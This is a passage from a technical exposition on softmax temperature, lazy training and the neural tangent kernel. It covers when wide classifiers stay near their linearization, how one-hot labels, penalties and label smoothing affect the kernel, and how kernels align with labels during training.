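Changing β alone also changes the starting scaled logits. To vary the two separately, Agarwala and colleagues added together two copies of a network with the same hidden weights and correlated output weights. A negative correlation makes their outputs partly cancel, which shrinks the starting logits. If only one copy trains, the kernel doesn't depend on the correlation.

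Agarwala and colleagues applied this to wide residual networks on CIFAR-10, without batch normalization (a layer that standardizes the hidden values across each batch). The best learning rate was proportional to 1/β. A gradient step moves the weights by an amount proportional to ηβ, so this keeps the first steps the same size at every temperature. It also makes τ_nl roughly constant when counted in steps. They suggest that the best learning rate brings in nonlinear effects as early as possible without making training unstable. With η proportional to 1/β, the effective learning rate is proportional to β, so networks with a small β still learn slowly at first.

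Accuracy after 20 steps was lowest for small β and for large starting logits, as the theory predicted. But this early accuracy did not predict the final accuracy, which was best at β ≈ 0.01 and generally worse at larger values. Above a certain β, the final accuracy stopped depending on β, as expected if those networks stayed close to their linearizations throughout training. The size of the starting logits had little effect on final accuracy unless they were very large. The final scaled logits were similar across most settings, so differences in confidence don't explain the differences in accuracy.

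Other networks had very different optimal values. With batch normalization, the CIFAR-10 network was more accurate at every β and did best at β ≈ 10. For ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual network, on ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes), the best accuracy came at β = 0.3:

| Training method | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| standard | 76.51% |
| dropout | 76.80% |
| label smoothing | 77.17% |
| β = 0.3 | 77.37% |

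This network used batch normalization. Without normalization, ResNet-50 did not perform best with β below 1, the reverse of the pattern on CIFAR-10. A recurrent network that classified IMDB film reviews as positive or negative did best on average near β = 1, though its best single runs came at smaller values.

Agarwala and colleagues conclude that β is worth tuning between 0.01 and 10. Below 0.01, training on CIFAR-10 became unstable. Some of the ten runs, each with a different random seed, failed and lowered the average accuracy, though the best run was still good. In the 2023 version of the paper, they describe this as sensitivity to the random seed. The theory covers only early training and does not predict the best β. The experiments are consistent with the idea that leaving the kernel regime early helps, except for the batch-normalized CIFAR-10 network.

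Later work supports the link between small output scale and larger changes inside the network. *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength* (2024) divides the final layer by a constant γ, so a large γ acts like a small β. As γ grows, training moves from kernel behaviour to substantial changes in the hidden features. When training uses each example only once, performance is often best at large γ, if the learning rate is tuned to match.

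Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2025) examined those features in *Unpacking Softmax*. At a high temperature, every prediction starts near uniform, and the network has to enlarge its logits to reduce the loss. It does this partly by aligning the weights of successive layers along a few directions, which then grow much faster than the rest. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the rank of the logits (roughly, the number of independent directions they use) was 947 with standard training and 128 with small starting logits. In tests with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the compressed networks were better at detecting images from an unfamiliar dataset, but their final-layer features were less useful for classifying unfamiliar data. Masarczyk and colleagues attribute the compression to the size of the starting logits, which Agarwala and colleagues found to matter little for accuracy. But raising the temperature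 changes both β and the starting scaled logits, so it is impossible to determine which is responsible by varying the temperature alone.

*Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification* (2025) found that networks trained at higher temperatures converged faster and reached lower test error. At a shared learning rate, however, the fixed-kernel theory predicts slower learning at higher temperatures, because ηβ² is smaller. This may be partly because the low-temperature runs took overly large steps, since misclassified examples produce very large gradients when β is large. Cutting the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 narrowed the difference in speed, but the higher-temperature run still ended up more accurate.

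Researchers are also trying to calculate β instead of searching for it. *Analytical Softmax Temperature Setting from Feature Dimensions for Model- and Domain-Robust Classification* (Sakai, 2025) proposes setting β from the number of features. *Temperature in Cosine-Based SoftMax Loss* estimates β during training for classifiers whose logits are cosines. These classifiers need a large β because cosines lie between −1 and 1. With 1,000 classes and β = 1, even a cosine of 1 for the correct class and −1 for every other class gives the correct class a probability of only 0.007.

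### Any model trains lazily if its output is large enough

In *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) call training *lazy* when a model stays close to its linearization until training stops. They show that nearly any smooth model trains this way if its output starts at zero and is multiplied by a large enough factor.

Their criterion compares two effects of one small gradient step. Let h be the vector of the model's outputs on the training set, Dh its matrix of derivatives with respect to the weights, D²h its second derivatives, and F the loss. The step lowers the loss by a fraction η‖∇F‖²/F. It moves the weights by η‖∇F‖, so it changes Dh by a fraction of at most η‖∇F‖ ‖D²h‖/‖Dh‖. Training is lazy if the loss falls by a much larger fraction than the derivatives change. For squared error, ‖∇F‖ is approximately ‖Dh‖ ‖h − y‖, and the condition becomes

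κ = ‖h − y‖ × ‖D²h‖/‖Dh‖² ≪ 1

with every term taken at the starting weights. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Multiplying the output by α gives

κ(α) = (1/α) ‖αh − y‖ × ‖D²h‖/‖Dh‖²

In the two-weight example, ‖D²h‖ is 1 and ‖Dh‖² is 2. If h = ab − 1 and the target is 1, then κ = 1/(2α), so α = 10 gives 0.05. If h = ab, which starts at 1, then κ = (α − 1)/(2α) for α above 1, which approaches 0.5 as α grows. The starting output grows with α and training has to undo it, so the argument needs a starting output near zero. Chizat and colleagues achieve this by subtracting the starting output, or by pairing each hidden unit with a copy that has the opposite output weight.

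"On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming" multiplies the model's output by α and divides the loss by α² to keep the speed of training comparable. For a softmax classifier, this is the same as setting β = α and choosing the learning rate so that ηβ² = 1. The paper's theorem for a fixed training time covers this case. It shows that the distance the weights move and the gap between the model's outputs and those of its linearization are both of order 1/α, though the constants can grow exponentially with the training time. The paper's bounds for unlimited training require a strongly convex loss, which rules out cross-entropy.

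They also tested whether lazy training could explain the success of practical networks. They trained widened versions of VGG-11 (a convolutional network) and a ResNet on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy, once normally and once with α = 10⁷:

| Network | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, standard | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| VGG-11, lazy | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| ResNet, standard | 99.4% | 91.0% |
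| ResNet, lazy | 55.0% | 56.7% |

The lazy networks did worse than a much simpler method, linear classifiers on fixed random features, which reach 84.2% on the same test. But the lazy networks also failed to fit their training data, which Chizat and colleagues attribute to a badly conditioned linearization, in which some error patterns shrink extremely slowly. The results therefore show that these networks perform badly when trained lazily, but not how well their kernels would do if training ran to completion.

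### Is a wide network lazy for the same reason?

Liu and colleagues object that output scaling does not explain why the kernel stays constant in wide networks. They factor κ into the gap ‖h − y‖ and the ratio ‖D²h‖/‖Dh‖². Scaling up the output, they argue, shrinks only the gap, because fitting αh to y is the same as fitting h to the much smaller target y/α, while widening the network shrinks only the ratio, because the second derivatives shrink. They add that ordinary wide networks start with outputs of order 1, not zero, and that practitioners don't shrink the targets.

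The split is partly a matter of bookkeeping. If we treat αh as the model and keep the original target, the gap stays the same and the ratio falls by a factor of α, since the second derivatives grow by α and the squared gradient by α². A different split avoids this ambiguity. For a single output with gradient g and Hessian H, write

κ = (‖αh − y‖ / (α‖g‖)) × (‖H‖/‖g‖)

The first factor is the distance that the weights must travel to reach the target, according to the linear approximation. The second is the fraction by which the gradient can change per unit of distance. In the second factor α cancels, so output scaling can only shorten the trip. Here are approximate values for the one-hidden-layer tanh network from earlier, at x = 1 and with a gap of 1 between the starting output and the target:

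| Network | Distance to travel | Gradient change per unit distance | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| width 100, output divided by √m | 1.47 | 0.113 | 0.167 |
| the same, output multiplied by 10 | 0.147 | 0.113 | 0.017 |
| width 10,000, output divided by √m | 1.47 | 0.011 | 0.017 |
| width 10,000, output divided by m | 147 | 0.011 | 1.67 |

The middle two rows have the same κ, but the mechanisms differ, as Liu and colleagues say. The narrow network with a scaled output is as curved as before, but its parameters barely move. The wide network's parameters move as far as the original network's, but the wide network is much closer to linear over that distance.

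The last row limits the objection, though. With the output divided by m, the weights must move a hundred times further, so the network is not lazy despite its width. Chizat and colleagues' bound for networks with one hidden layer agrees with this. If the sum over hidden units is multiplied by s, κ is at most of order 1/√m + 1/(ms). This bound vanishes as the width grows if s = 1/√m, but not if s = 1/m. The 1/√m term comes from the random starting output, and it shrinks with width, so a wide network's output doesn't need to start at zero.

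Liu and colleagues showed that width alone does not keep the kernel of the softmax outputs constant, because softmax makes the last layer nonlinear. Output scaling would keep it constant if the model subtracted its starting probabilities and multiplied the difference by a large α, because the probabilities would then need to change by only about 1/α. The scaled outputs would no longer form a probability distribution, so this is not a practical classifier.

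## Why one-hot labels eventually break the approximation, and what prevents it

With one-hot labels, cross-entropy has no minimum at finite logits. For two classes, the loss on an example is log(1 + exp(−f)), where f is the logit in favour of the correct class. A loss of 0.01 needs a logit of about 4.6, and every further hundredfold reduction adds about another 4.6. The weights have to move to produce these logits, and in the earlier tanh network, whose gradient norm never exceeds 1, raising the logit by 4.6 takes a move of at least 4.6. The arguments for a constant kernel work inside a ball around the starting weights whose radius stays the same as the width grows, but no such ball contains weights with zero loss.

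This alone does not show that the kernel of a real network must change, because training might never get close to zero loss. Logistic regression on overlapping classes, for example, settles at finite weights even with one-hot labels. Yu and colleagues closed this gap with a proof by contradiction.

### Why the kernel cannot stay fixed forever

The proof covers two-class problems, gradient flow, and fully connected or residual ReLU networks of any finite width. Let λ_min be the smallest eigenvalue of the limiting kernel matrix on the N training examples. Suppose every entry of the empirical kernel matrix stays within λ_min/(2N²) of its limit for all time. A contradiction follows in three steps.

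1. Changing the entries of a symmetric matrix moves its smallest eigenvalue by at most the sum of the absolute changes. The matrix has N² entries, so the eigenvalue moves by at most λ_min/2 and never falls below λ_min/2.
2. The training loss falls at the rate η rᵀΘ̂r, where r lists the errors on all the examples. This rate is now at least η(λ_min/2)‖r‖². If the loss levelled off above zero, at least one error would stay above some fixed size, so the loss would keep falling at some minimum speed and eventually become negative, which is impossible. The loss must therefore go to zero, and every correct logit must go to infinity.
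3. A logit is a sum of m products, each an output weight times a hidden activation. If the sum grows without limit, so does at least one activation or one output weight of an active unit. Both appear in the kernel. The gradients of the output weights contribute the squared activations, and the gradients of the last hidden layer's biases contribute 2/m times the squared output weights of the active units. The kernel therefore grows without limit too, which contradicts the starting assumption.

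So at some time, some entry of the kernel differs from its limit by at least λ_min/(2N²), whatever the width and the starting weights.

The two-weight network f = ab shows the third step in miniature. Its kernel a² + b² is never smaller than 2|ab|, so the logit cannot go to infinity without the kernel. Applying the same inequality to the two contributions in the third step gives

Θ̂(x, x) ≥ √(8/m) |f(x)|

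for the fully connected network.

The lower bound does not depend on the width, so widening the network cannot keep the kernel close to its limit for all time. But the bound is small. For the two inputs at 60 degrees, where λ_min is 1.058, it is 0.13, compared with a diagonal kernel value of 2. With 1,000 examples and λ_min = 0.1, it is 5 × 10⁻⁸, and tightening the first step to allow λ_min/(2N) raises it only to 5 × 10⁻⁵. The theorem therefore shows that the kernel cannot stay fixed forever, but not that it changes much. It also does not bound how soon the change happens. At width 2,000 the factor √(8/m) is 0.063, so a kernel value below 10 is compatible with logits as large as 158. Since logits grow only logarithmically under a fixed kernel, the change that the third step guarantees might take an extremely long time to occur.

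In experiments the kernel moves much sooner. Yu and colleagues placed six training points evenly around a circle and gave them alternating labels, a hard pattern for the kernel because it treats neighbouring points as similar. They trained a network with three hidden layers of width 2,000 for 10,000 epochs (passes through the data) at a learning rate of 0.1. The outputs at all six points kept growing in magnitude, and the kernel moved steadily away from its starting shape. They then trained a four-layer network of width 500 to tell odd from even MNIST digits, for 100,000 epochs at a learning rate of 0.5. The kernel values they tracked at three points also drifted away. Each experiment trained at only one width, so neither shows how the drift depends on width. The speed suggests that the ordinary curvature of a finite network causes most of the early drift, not the mechanism in the proof.

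Yu and colleagues do not know how fast the kernel diverges, and they have not proved that its values go to infinity, although they appear to in the experiments. The proof derives the divergence of the logits from an assumption that it later refutes, so it does not rule out that the kernel matrix instead drifts toward a singular one and slows training.

### Fixed training time or fixed width

The theorem is consistent with the earlier result for a fixed training time T because the two take the limits in different orders. For any fixed T, a wide enough network keeps its kernel nearly constant until T. But once the width is fixed, the kernel eventually changes by at least λ_min/(2N²) during training, so widening the network only delays the change.

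How wide must the network be for a given training time? The earlier argument bounded the accumulated error by √2 × T, which is pessimistic, since the errors shrink as the classifier learns. Ji and Telgarsky (2019), in *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error*, found a much better bound for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. They trained only the hidden weights, using the two-class cross-entropy loss averaged over the examples. Let γ be the margin by which the limiting kernel's features separate the two classes, which is positive as long as no two inputs are parallel. For a target loss ε and a small failure probability δ, define

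R = 4(√(2 ln(4N/δ)) + ln(4/ε))/γ

If the width m is at least 4096R²/γ⁶, the average training loss over the first 2R²/(ηε) steps is at most ε with probability at least 1 − 3δ. During those steps, no hidden unit's weights move further than 4R/(γ√m).

The required width grows with the square of ln(1/ε), whereas earlier proofs needed a power of 1/ε, of N or of 1/δ. The improvement comes from the fact that the size of the error on an example never exceeds the loss on that example. As the loss falls, the errors fall with it, and their running total, which limits how far each unit can move, grows only logarithmically with 1/ε.

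The theorem's constants are enormous. With N = 1,000, δ = 0.01, γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the sufficient width is about 8 × 10¹⁴ units. Lowering ε to 0.0001 only doubles the width, but training takes about 200 times as many steps. The theorem is therefore useful for understanding how the sufficient width grows, but not for choosing a width. The sufficient width also grows as 1/γ⁸, partly because R contains 1/γ. Ji and Telgarsky show that γ can shrink to about 1/√N for random labels, which makes the sufficient width grow as N⁴. For a noisy version of the XOR function, which has more structure, γ shrinks only like 1/ln N.

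Taheri and Thrampoulidis (2023), in *Generalization and Stability of Interpolating Neural Networks with Minimal Width*, reached a similar conclusion for smooth activation functions without linearizing the network. They show that, at any weights, the most negative curvature of the training loss has magnitude at most a constant times the loss divided by √m, where m is the network's width. The loss therefore becomes closer to convex as the network widens and as training reduces it. When the limiting kernel separates the data, a width of order log⁴ T is enough for the loss to fall roughly like 1/T over a training time T, while the weights move a distance of order log T. This means the result covers a network of width m up to a training time of about exp(c m^(1/4)) for some constant c.

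The earlier curvature bound implies that the kernel of a network with one hidden layer and fixed output weights changes by at most a constant times this distance divided by √m. This limit on the change is of order log T/√m, so squaring the training time doubles it, and making the network four times wider halves it.

Ji and Telgarsky's network is also an example where the kernel stays bounded as the logits grow. Its output weights are fixed at +1 or −1, and for inputs of length 1 its gradient has length at most 1, so Θ̂(x, x) never exceeds 1. The third step of Yu and colleagues' proof requires training both the output weights and the layer beneath them.

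### How small the loss must be before the kernel regime ends

Training time is an awkward measure here, because the logits change so slowly late in training. Moroshko, Woodworth and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification*, used the training loss instead and asked how small it must become before a classifier leaves the kernel regime. They studied *diagonal linear networks*, in which each input coordinate has its own chain of weights. With depth D, the output is

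f(x) = Σᵢ (uᵢᴰ − vᵢᴰ) xᵢ

All the weights start at the same value α, so the output starts at zero at any scale. The loss is exp(−f) for a correct logit f, which behaves like cross-entropy when f is large.

The case with depth 2, one input coordinate and x = 1 can be solved by hand. Gradient flow keeps the product uv at its starting value α², and the kernel is

4(u² + v²) = 4√(f² + 4α⁴)

The kernel hardly changes while f is much smaller than 2α², and then grows in proportion to f. It has grown by half when f reaches √5 α²:

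| Starting scale α | Kernel at the start | Logit when the kernel has grown by half | Loss at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 2.2 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 72 | 20 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 10 | 800 | 224 | 8 × 10⁻⁹⁸ |

Moroshko and colleagues prove the general version, in which the kernel regime ends when log(1/ε) becomes comparable to αᴰ, where ε is the training loss. Before that point, the classifier approaches the maximum-margin solution for the kernel, which in this model has the smallest sum of squared coefficients. Long after it, a network of depth 2 approaches the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values, which tends to use fewer input coordinates. At intermediate stages, the solution interpolates between these two. The results for the later stages assume that the examples nearest the boundary stay the same. In simulations where these examples changed, the path departed from the prediction.

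Training approaches the kernel solution if α goes to infinity before the training time does, and a different classifier if the training time goes to infinity first. Under squared error the order makes no difference, because the network stays close to its linearization throughout training.

Leaving the kernel regime can require a loss far lower than any real training run reaches. On a dataset of three points with α = 100, it took a loss of about 10⁻⁸⁷⁰⁰. Even with α = 1, getting close to the final limit took a loss of about 10⁻⁴³⁴. Moroshko and colleagues could train to such low losses only by dividing each gradient by the loss, which stops the steps from shrinking. Deeper networks did not need as low a loss to get near the final limit. At moderate starting scales and realistic losses, the classifier was close to neither limit. The same is probably true of an ordinary network, so neither the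 fixed-kernel solution nor the infinite-time solution necessarily describes it well.

### Two ways to keep the kernel fixed for all time

In 2026, Plenk and colleagues proved that a wide classifier can stay in the kernel regime forever if training has a reason to stop at finite logits. One way to provide it is the earlier penalty on distance, (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖². The other is label smoothing, or any other targets that give every class some probability. In both cases, with high probability over the starting weights,

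‖z(x, t) − z_lin(x, t)‖ ≤ C (log m)ᶜ/√m

for every input x in a bounded region and every time t ≥ 0, once m is large enough. The linearized network z_lin trains in the same way, and the constants C and c do not depend on the width.

The penalty works because it limits the distance that the weights can travel. Gradient flow never increases the total objective, and the penalty starts at zero. If the starting loss is L₀, the penalty can therefore never exceed L₀, so

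‖θ − θ₀‖ ≤ √(2L₀/λ)

at all times, for a network of any width. Inside a ball of this radius, a wide enough network is nearly linear. Plenk and colleagues also show that training converges quickly there. The second derivative of the objective has three parts: a curvature term that shrinks with width, a term that is never negative because cross-entropy is convex in the logits, and λ times the identity from the penalty. In a wide network the sum is at least λ/2 in every direction, so the gradient shrinks at least as fast as exp(−ηλt/2).

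The penalty must pull the weights toward their starting values. Ordinary weight decay pulls them toward zero, so the penalty is already large when training starts and the bound above fails. Plenk and colleagues cite a result by Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari that, under gradient flow, this decay drives the output of an infinitely wide network to zero for every input.

The two remedies place different conditions on the problem:

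| | Penalty on distance, λ > 0 | No penalty, λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | any, including one-hot | positive probability on every class |
| Loss as a function of the logits | convex, with a bounded gradient | strictly convex, with a squared gradient between two multiples of the excess loss |
| Limiting kernel | need not be positive definite | positive definite |
| Which logits stay close | all of them | those measured against a reference class, or centred logits |

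The conditions on the loss need to hold only where the loss is no larger than at the start. The excess loss is the gap between the current loss and the lowest possible one. Cross-entropy satisfies the conditions in the first column because the prediction error has bounded length. With ordinary softmax, it fails the strict convexity condition in the second column, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Without a penalty, nothing corrects a small difference between the two networks' average logits, so this difference can grow in proportion to t. It doesn't affect the probabilities, which differ between the networks by at most half the bound on the difference in centred logits.

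If the loss is not convex in the logit, the penalty can leave gradient flow stuck far from the target. Suppose we replace cross-entropy with the squared error of the probability, for one example with target 0.5, a kernel value of 1 and λ = 0.01. Plenk and colleagues show that if the logit starts at 5.5, the objective has two minima, near 0.98 and 5.24. Gradient flow stops at the second, where the probability is still 0.995, because the squared error has almost no slope there and even a weak penalty can hold the logit in place.

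### How wide the network has to be

The width m needed for these bounds to hold can be very large, especially for label smoothing, where the bound depends on how flat the loss can get. The proof uses the fact that an example's loss never exceeds K₀, the starting loss of the whole training set, so the predicted probability of a class with target y_k is at least exp(−K₀/y_k). For a single example with K₀ = 0.69 and a smoothed target of 0.05, this lower bound is about one in a million, and it shrinks exponentially as more examples add to K₀. The sufficient width increases as this bound falls. The guarantee is very pessimistic, since the curvature at the minimum in this example is 0.0475, but it suggests that label smoothing needs a much wider network than the penalty does.

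Plenk and colleagues found the same ordering in an experiment. They repeated the odd-or-even MNIST task with a four-layer network and tracked Θ̂(x, x) for three images:

| Training | What the kernel did |
|---|---|
| one-hot labels, no penalty | kept drifting away from its starting value |
| label smoothing, no penalty | settled, but well away from its starting value |
| penalty with λ = 0.01 | stayed almost constant, even at a fairly low width |

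The comparison measured the kernel, not accuracy. Holding a network near its starting weights makes the theory accurate, but it also stops the network from changing its features. The lazy networks that Chizat and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 did far worse than ordinary ones.

Soft targets can also reduce the width needed to classify the training data correctly. *A Theoretical Analysis of Soft-Label vs Hard-Label Training in Neural Networks* (Mandal, Lin and Srikant, 2024) compares training a small *student* model on one-hot labels with training it on the predicted probabilities of a larger *teacher* model. The student has one hidden layer of ReLU units, and only the hidden weights are trained. After each step, the algorithm checks how far each unit's weights are from their initial values and moves any that are more than B/√m away back to that distance, which acts like a hard version of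 the penalty.

For an average classification error of at most ε, the sufficient widths grow as follows, apart from constants and logarithms of N:

- with one-hot labels, ln²(1/ε)/γ⁴
- with soft labels, 1/(γ²ε)

For γ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, ignoring logarithms, the two expressions are 160,000 for one-hot labels and 4,000 for soft labels. For γ = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, they are 16 and 400. Soft labels therefore have the advantage when the classes are hard to separate. Mandal and colleagues state the condition as γ ≤ ε, though the expressions cross at about γ² = ε. Both widths are sufficient, so the comparison does not prove that a student with one-hot labels needs the larger one.

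The difference comes from how far the weights must move. The theoretical teacher is an infinitely wide network that never gives the correct class a probability above about 0.62. A student can match it with B = 1, while one-hot labels require a B of about 150 in the first example. The 1/ε in the second expression also comes from the teacher's mild labels, because when the target is barely above 0.5, a small error in the student's probability can change its predicted class.

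Mandal and colleagues also trained very small students on MNIST to tell the digits 5 to 9 from 0 to 4, with a teacher of 512 hidden units:

| Digits included | Student's hidden units | Accuracy, one-hot labels | Accuracy, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 8 | 95.77% | 96.58% |
| all | 4 | 88.84% | 95.62% |
| all but 1, 4, 7 and 9 | 8 | 97.19% | 97.67% |
| all but 1, 4, 7 and 9 | 4 | 93.04% | 95.83% |

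Soft labels helped most for the smallest student and the harder dataset, as the theory predicts. But a network with four hidden units is far from the kernel regime, and its teacher was a finite trained network, so the results do not confirm the explanation.

### What the regularized network converges to

The earlier formula for a network trained with the penalty gives each example a weight equal to its remaining error divided by λ. The errors depend on the trained logits, so the formula is really an equation to solve. Plenk and colleagues solve it on the training inputs first. Stack the logits of all the training examples into one vector z and define

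Φ(z) = λz − Θ r(z)

where Θ is the kernel matrix of the training set and r(z) is the vector of errors at those logits. The trained logits are the solution of Φ(z) = λz₀, where z₀ holds the starting logits. Since the loss is convex, there is exactly one solution. The errors at that solution then give the logits at any other input, without any simulation of training.

For one training example and a single logit, the equation is λ(z − z₀) = Θ(x, x)/(1 + eᶻ). With Θ(x, x) = 2 and a starting logit of zero, the solutions are:

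| λ | Trained logit | Probability of the correct class | Distance the weights move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.13 | 0.894 | 1.5 |
| 0.01 | 3.91 | 0.980 | 2.8 |
| 0.001 | 5.83 | 0.997 | 4.1 |

Confidence and movement both grow slowly as the penalty weakens. At λ = 0.01, the general bound √(2L₀/λ) on the distance moved is 11.8, about four times the actual distance. For a test input at 60 degrees to the training input, with a kernel value of 0.942 and a starting logit of zero, the trained logit at λ = 0.01 is 0.942/2 × 3.91 = 1.84.

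The solution still depends on the random starting logits. In the same example with λ = 0.01, starting logits of −1, 0 and 1 lead to trained logits of 3.72, 3.91 and 4.14. Training removes about four fifths of the initial difference at the training input, and less at inputs that the training set hardly influences. The starting logits of a very wide network follow a known normal distribution, so we can draw them at random and solve the equation for each draw to get the spread of predictions that many separately trained networks would give. Plenk and colleagues did this for a one-dimensional problem with three classes, and the spread closely matched that of an ensemble of wide networks trained from different starting weights.

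This spread resembles Bayesian uncertainty but is not the same. The Bayesian model has an unknown function F that gives each class a score. Random noise of scale τ is added to the scores, and the label is the class with the highest total. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, the label probabilities are the softmax of F/τ. The prior, which is the distribution assumed for F before seeing any data, is a *Gaussian process*, meaning that the values of F at any set of inputs are jointly normal. Its covariance is Θ, and its mean is τ times the network's starting function. The most probable F given the data, divided by τ, is exactly the trained network with λ = τ². A stronger penalty therefore corresponds to assuming noisier labels, and each random initialization corresponds to a different prior mean.

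A Bayesian would keep the whole distribution over F instead of only the most probable function. The *Laplace approximation* replaces that distribution with a normal one centred on the most probable function. In the one-example case, it gives the trained logit a standard deviation of 0.64. The standard deviation over initializations, calculated with the same kind of linear approximation, is 0.21 if the starting logit has variance 1, as it does in the earlier ReLU network with one hidden layer. Plenk and colleagues prove that the Laplace variance is at least as large as the variance over initializations when the starting logits have covariance Θ, and a smaller starting covariance reduces the variance over initializations further. Disagreement among wide networks trained from different starting weights therefore understates the uncertainty that this Bayesian model assigns to their predictions.

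## How the kernel changes in networks of ordinary width

Yu and colleagues proved that the kernel must eventually change under one-hot labels, but they did not show when. In classifiers of ordinary width, it changes within the first few passes through the data, for reasons largely unrelated to one-hot labels. Most measurements of this change use squared error, which is easier to analyse, so applying them to softmax classifiers requires some caution.

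### How fast the kernel changes

Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, tracked the empirical kernel while training several networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The networks were ResNet20 (a 20-layer residual network), a 16-layer residual network with four times the usual number of channels, and a plain convolutional network with 32 to 128 channels per layer. The paper does not name the training loss. It measures the distance between two kernel matrices as one minus the cosine of the angle between them, which ignores overall growth. The kernel changed rapidly for two or three epochs and then kept changing at a slow, roughly constant speed. The same pattern appeared when the learning rate stayed constant, so it does not depend on lowering the learning rate late in training.

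They then tested how useful the changed kernel was. They trained a network normally for a while, replaced it with its linearization at that point, and continued training the linearized version. Switching after three or four epochs gave an error at least three times lower than linearizing at initialization. Switching after 30 to 90 epochs, out of 200, gave about the same error as ordinary training to the end. Some of this improvement doesn't come from the kernel, because the linearized network starts from the outputs the real network had reached at the switch.

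Large steps do not explain the whole gap between ordinary and linearized training. When Fort and colleagues continued ordinary training at a learning rate of 0.001, a hundred times lower than before, it still beat linearized training if the switch came in the first few epochs.

In *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022) extracted the kernel at different times during training, fitted a new predictor from scratch with each one, without using the network's outputs, and measured its test error. They used a small convolutional network with 64 channels in its first layer, trained with squared error to tell dogs from horses in 64,000 synthetic images that resemble CIFAR-10. The test error of these predictors stayed nearly flat for about 140 batches, or half an epoch. It then fell along a straight line on logarithmic axes until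 the training error dropped below 5%, at 32 epochs.

Vyas and colleagues conclude that the apparent shift from an early phase of fast change to a slow one comes from the choice of axes. For example, an error that falls as t^(−0.3) drops by 19% between epochs 1 and 2 but by only 1% between epochs 31 and 32. This is a fair objection to inferring a sudden transition from curves of kernel performance. It applies less directly to the distance between kernels, which Fort and colleagues also measured, because the kernel's change could slow down while its performance improves steadily.

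### The kernel aligns with the labels

In the infinite-width limit, the similarity between two inputs doesn't depend on their labels. During the training of real networks, it comes to depend on them. A common measure of this is the *alignment* between the kernel matrix G and the vector y of training labels,

A = yᵀGy / (‖y‖² ‖G‖)

where ‖G‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The alignment is 1 if G is proportional to yyᵀ, so that inputs with the same label are perfectly similar and inputs with opposite labels perfectly opposed. For the earlier pair of inputs at 60 degrees, with 2 on the diagonal of G and 0.942 off it, the alignment is 0.94 if both labels are 1 and 0.34 if the labels are 1 and −1.

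Shan and Bordelon (2021), in *A Theory of Neural Tangent Kernel Alignment and Its Influence on Training*, trained a network with two hidden layers of 500 ReLU units to separate odd from even MNIST digits. The kernel's alignment rose substantially before levelling off, and the training loss fell much faster than it would have with the starting kernel. The kernel also grew, which by itself speeds up training. But a model that used the starting kernel, scaled up to the size of the final one, still trained more slowly than the network.

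They explain the change with a simplified model for squared error, in which each input's feature vector moves in whatever direction reduces the loss fastest, at a speed set by a constant γ. If the outputs start at zero, the kernel ends at

G_final = G_start + γ yyᵀ

With labels 1 and −1 and γ = 2, the kernel matrix for the two inputs at 60 degrees ends with 4 on the diagonal and −1.058 off it, and its alignment with the labels rises from 0.34 to 0.86. The eigenvalue for the pattern (1, −1) rises from 1.058 to 5.058, so errors of that pattern shrink nearly five times faster at the end of training than at the start. This model is idealized, but Shan and Bordelon derived a similar final kernel for deep linear networks. They also predicted stronger alignment in deeper networks and confirmed this in ReLU networks.

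With several classes, alignment gives the kernel matrix a block structure. Seleznova, Weitzner and colleagues (2023), in *Neural (Tangent Kernel) Collapse*, model it with three numbers: a value γ_d for an input paired with itself, a smaller value γ_c for two inputs of the same class, and a still smaller value γ_n for two inputs of different classes. With n training examples in each of K classes, the kernel matrix for one logit then has three distinct eigenvalues:

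| Error pattern | Eigenvalue | With γ_d = 1, γ_c = 0.5, γ_n = 0.1, n = 100, K = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| average over the whole training set | γ_d − γ_c + n(γ_c − γ_n) + Kn γ_n | 140.5 |
| differences between class averages | γ_d − γ_c + n(γ_c − γ_n) | 40.5 |
| differences between examples of one class | γ_d − γ_c | 0.5 |

Under squared error, the network in this example corrects class averages 81 times faster than individual examples. It therefore quickly learns what a class has in common, but takes much longer to fit a mislabelled image. Under cross-entropy, the softmax Jacobian multiplies the kernel. This Jacobian is similar for every example early in training, so the same ordering should hold then, but it may not hold later.

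### What alignment does to the class-diagonal kernel

Seleznova and colleagues assume a class-diagonal kernel in their model. They found that the entries between different logits were small in a ResNet20 trained on MNIST, but Mohamadi and colleagues found large ones in networks on CIFAR-10.

Training also makes the diagonal entries unequal. The kernel for each logit comes to align mainly with the labels for its own class. For example, the kernel for the "cat" logit aligns mainly with the labels that separate cats from everything else. Shan and Bordelon call this *kernel specialization*. They found it in a network with 500-unit hidden layers trained on the ten MNIST digits, and in a convolutional network trained on two CIFAR-10 classes. Averaging the kernels of all the logits, as some earlier studies did, hides the effect.

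As an example of specialization, suppose a training example of class 1 has error (2/3, −1/3, −1/3), and its kernel values with another class 1 input are 1, 0.5 and 0.5 for the three logits. The second input's logits move in proportion to (0.667, −0.167, −0.167), so the correct logit gains 0.833 on each of the others. A class-diagonal kernel with the average value, 0.667, for every logit would give a gain of only 0.667. The changes no longer sum to zero, so the average logit drifts during training. This drift doesn't affect the softmax probabilities, but the sum of the logits is no longer conserved.

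### Neural collapse

Late in training, many classifiers reach a symmetric arrangement known as *neural collapse*. Call the values in the last hidden layer the *features* of an input. Neural collapse has four parts:

- The features of all training examples in a class converge to the class average.
- After subtracting the overall average, the class averages become equally long and equally far apart. With three classes they point 120 degrees apart, and with ten classes about 96 degrees.
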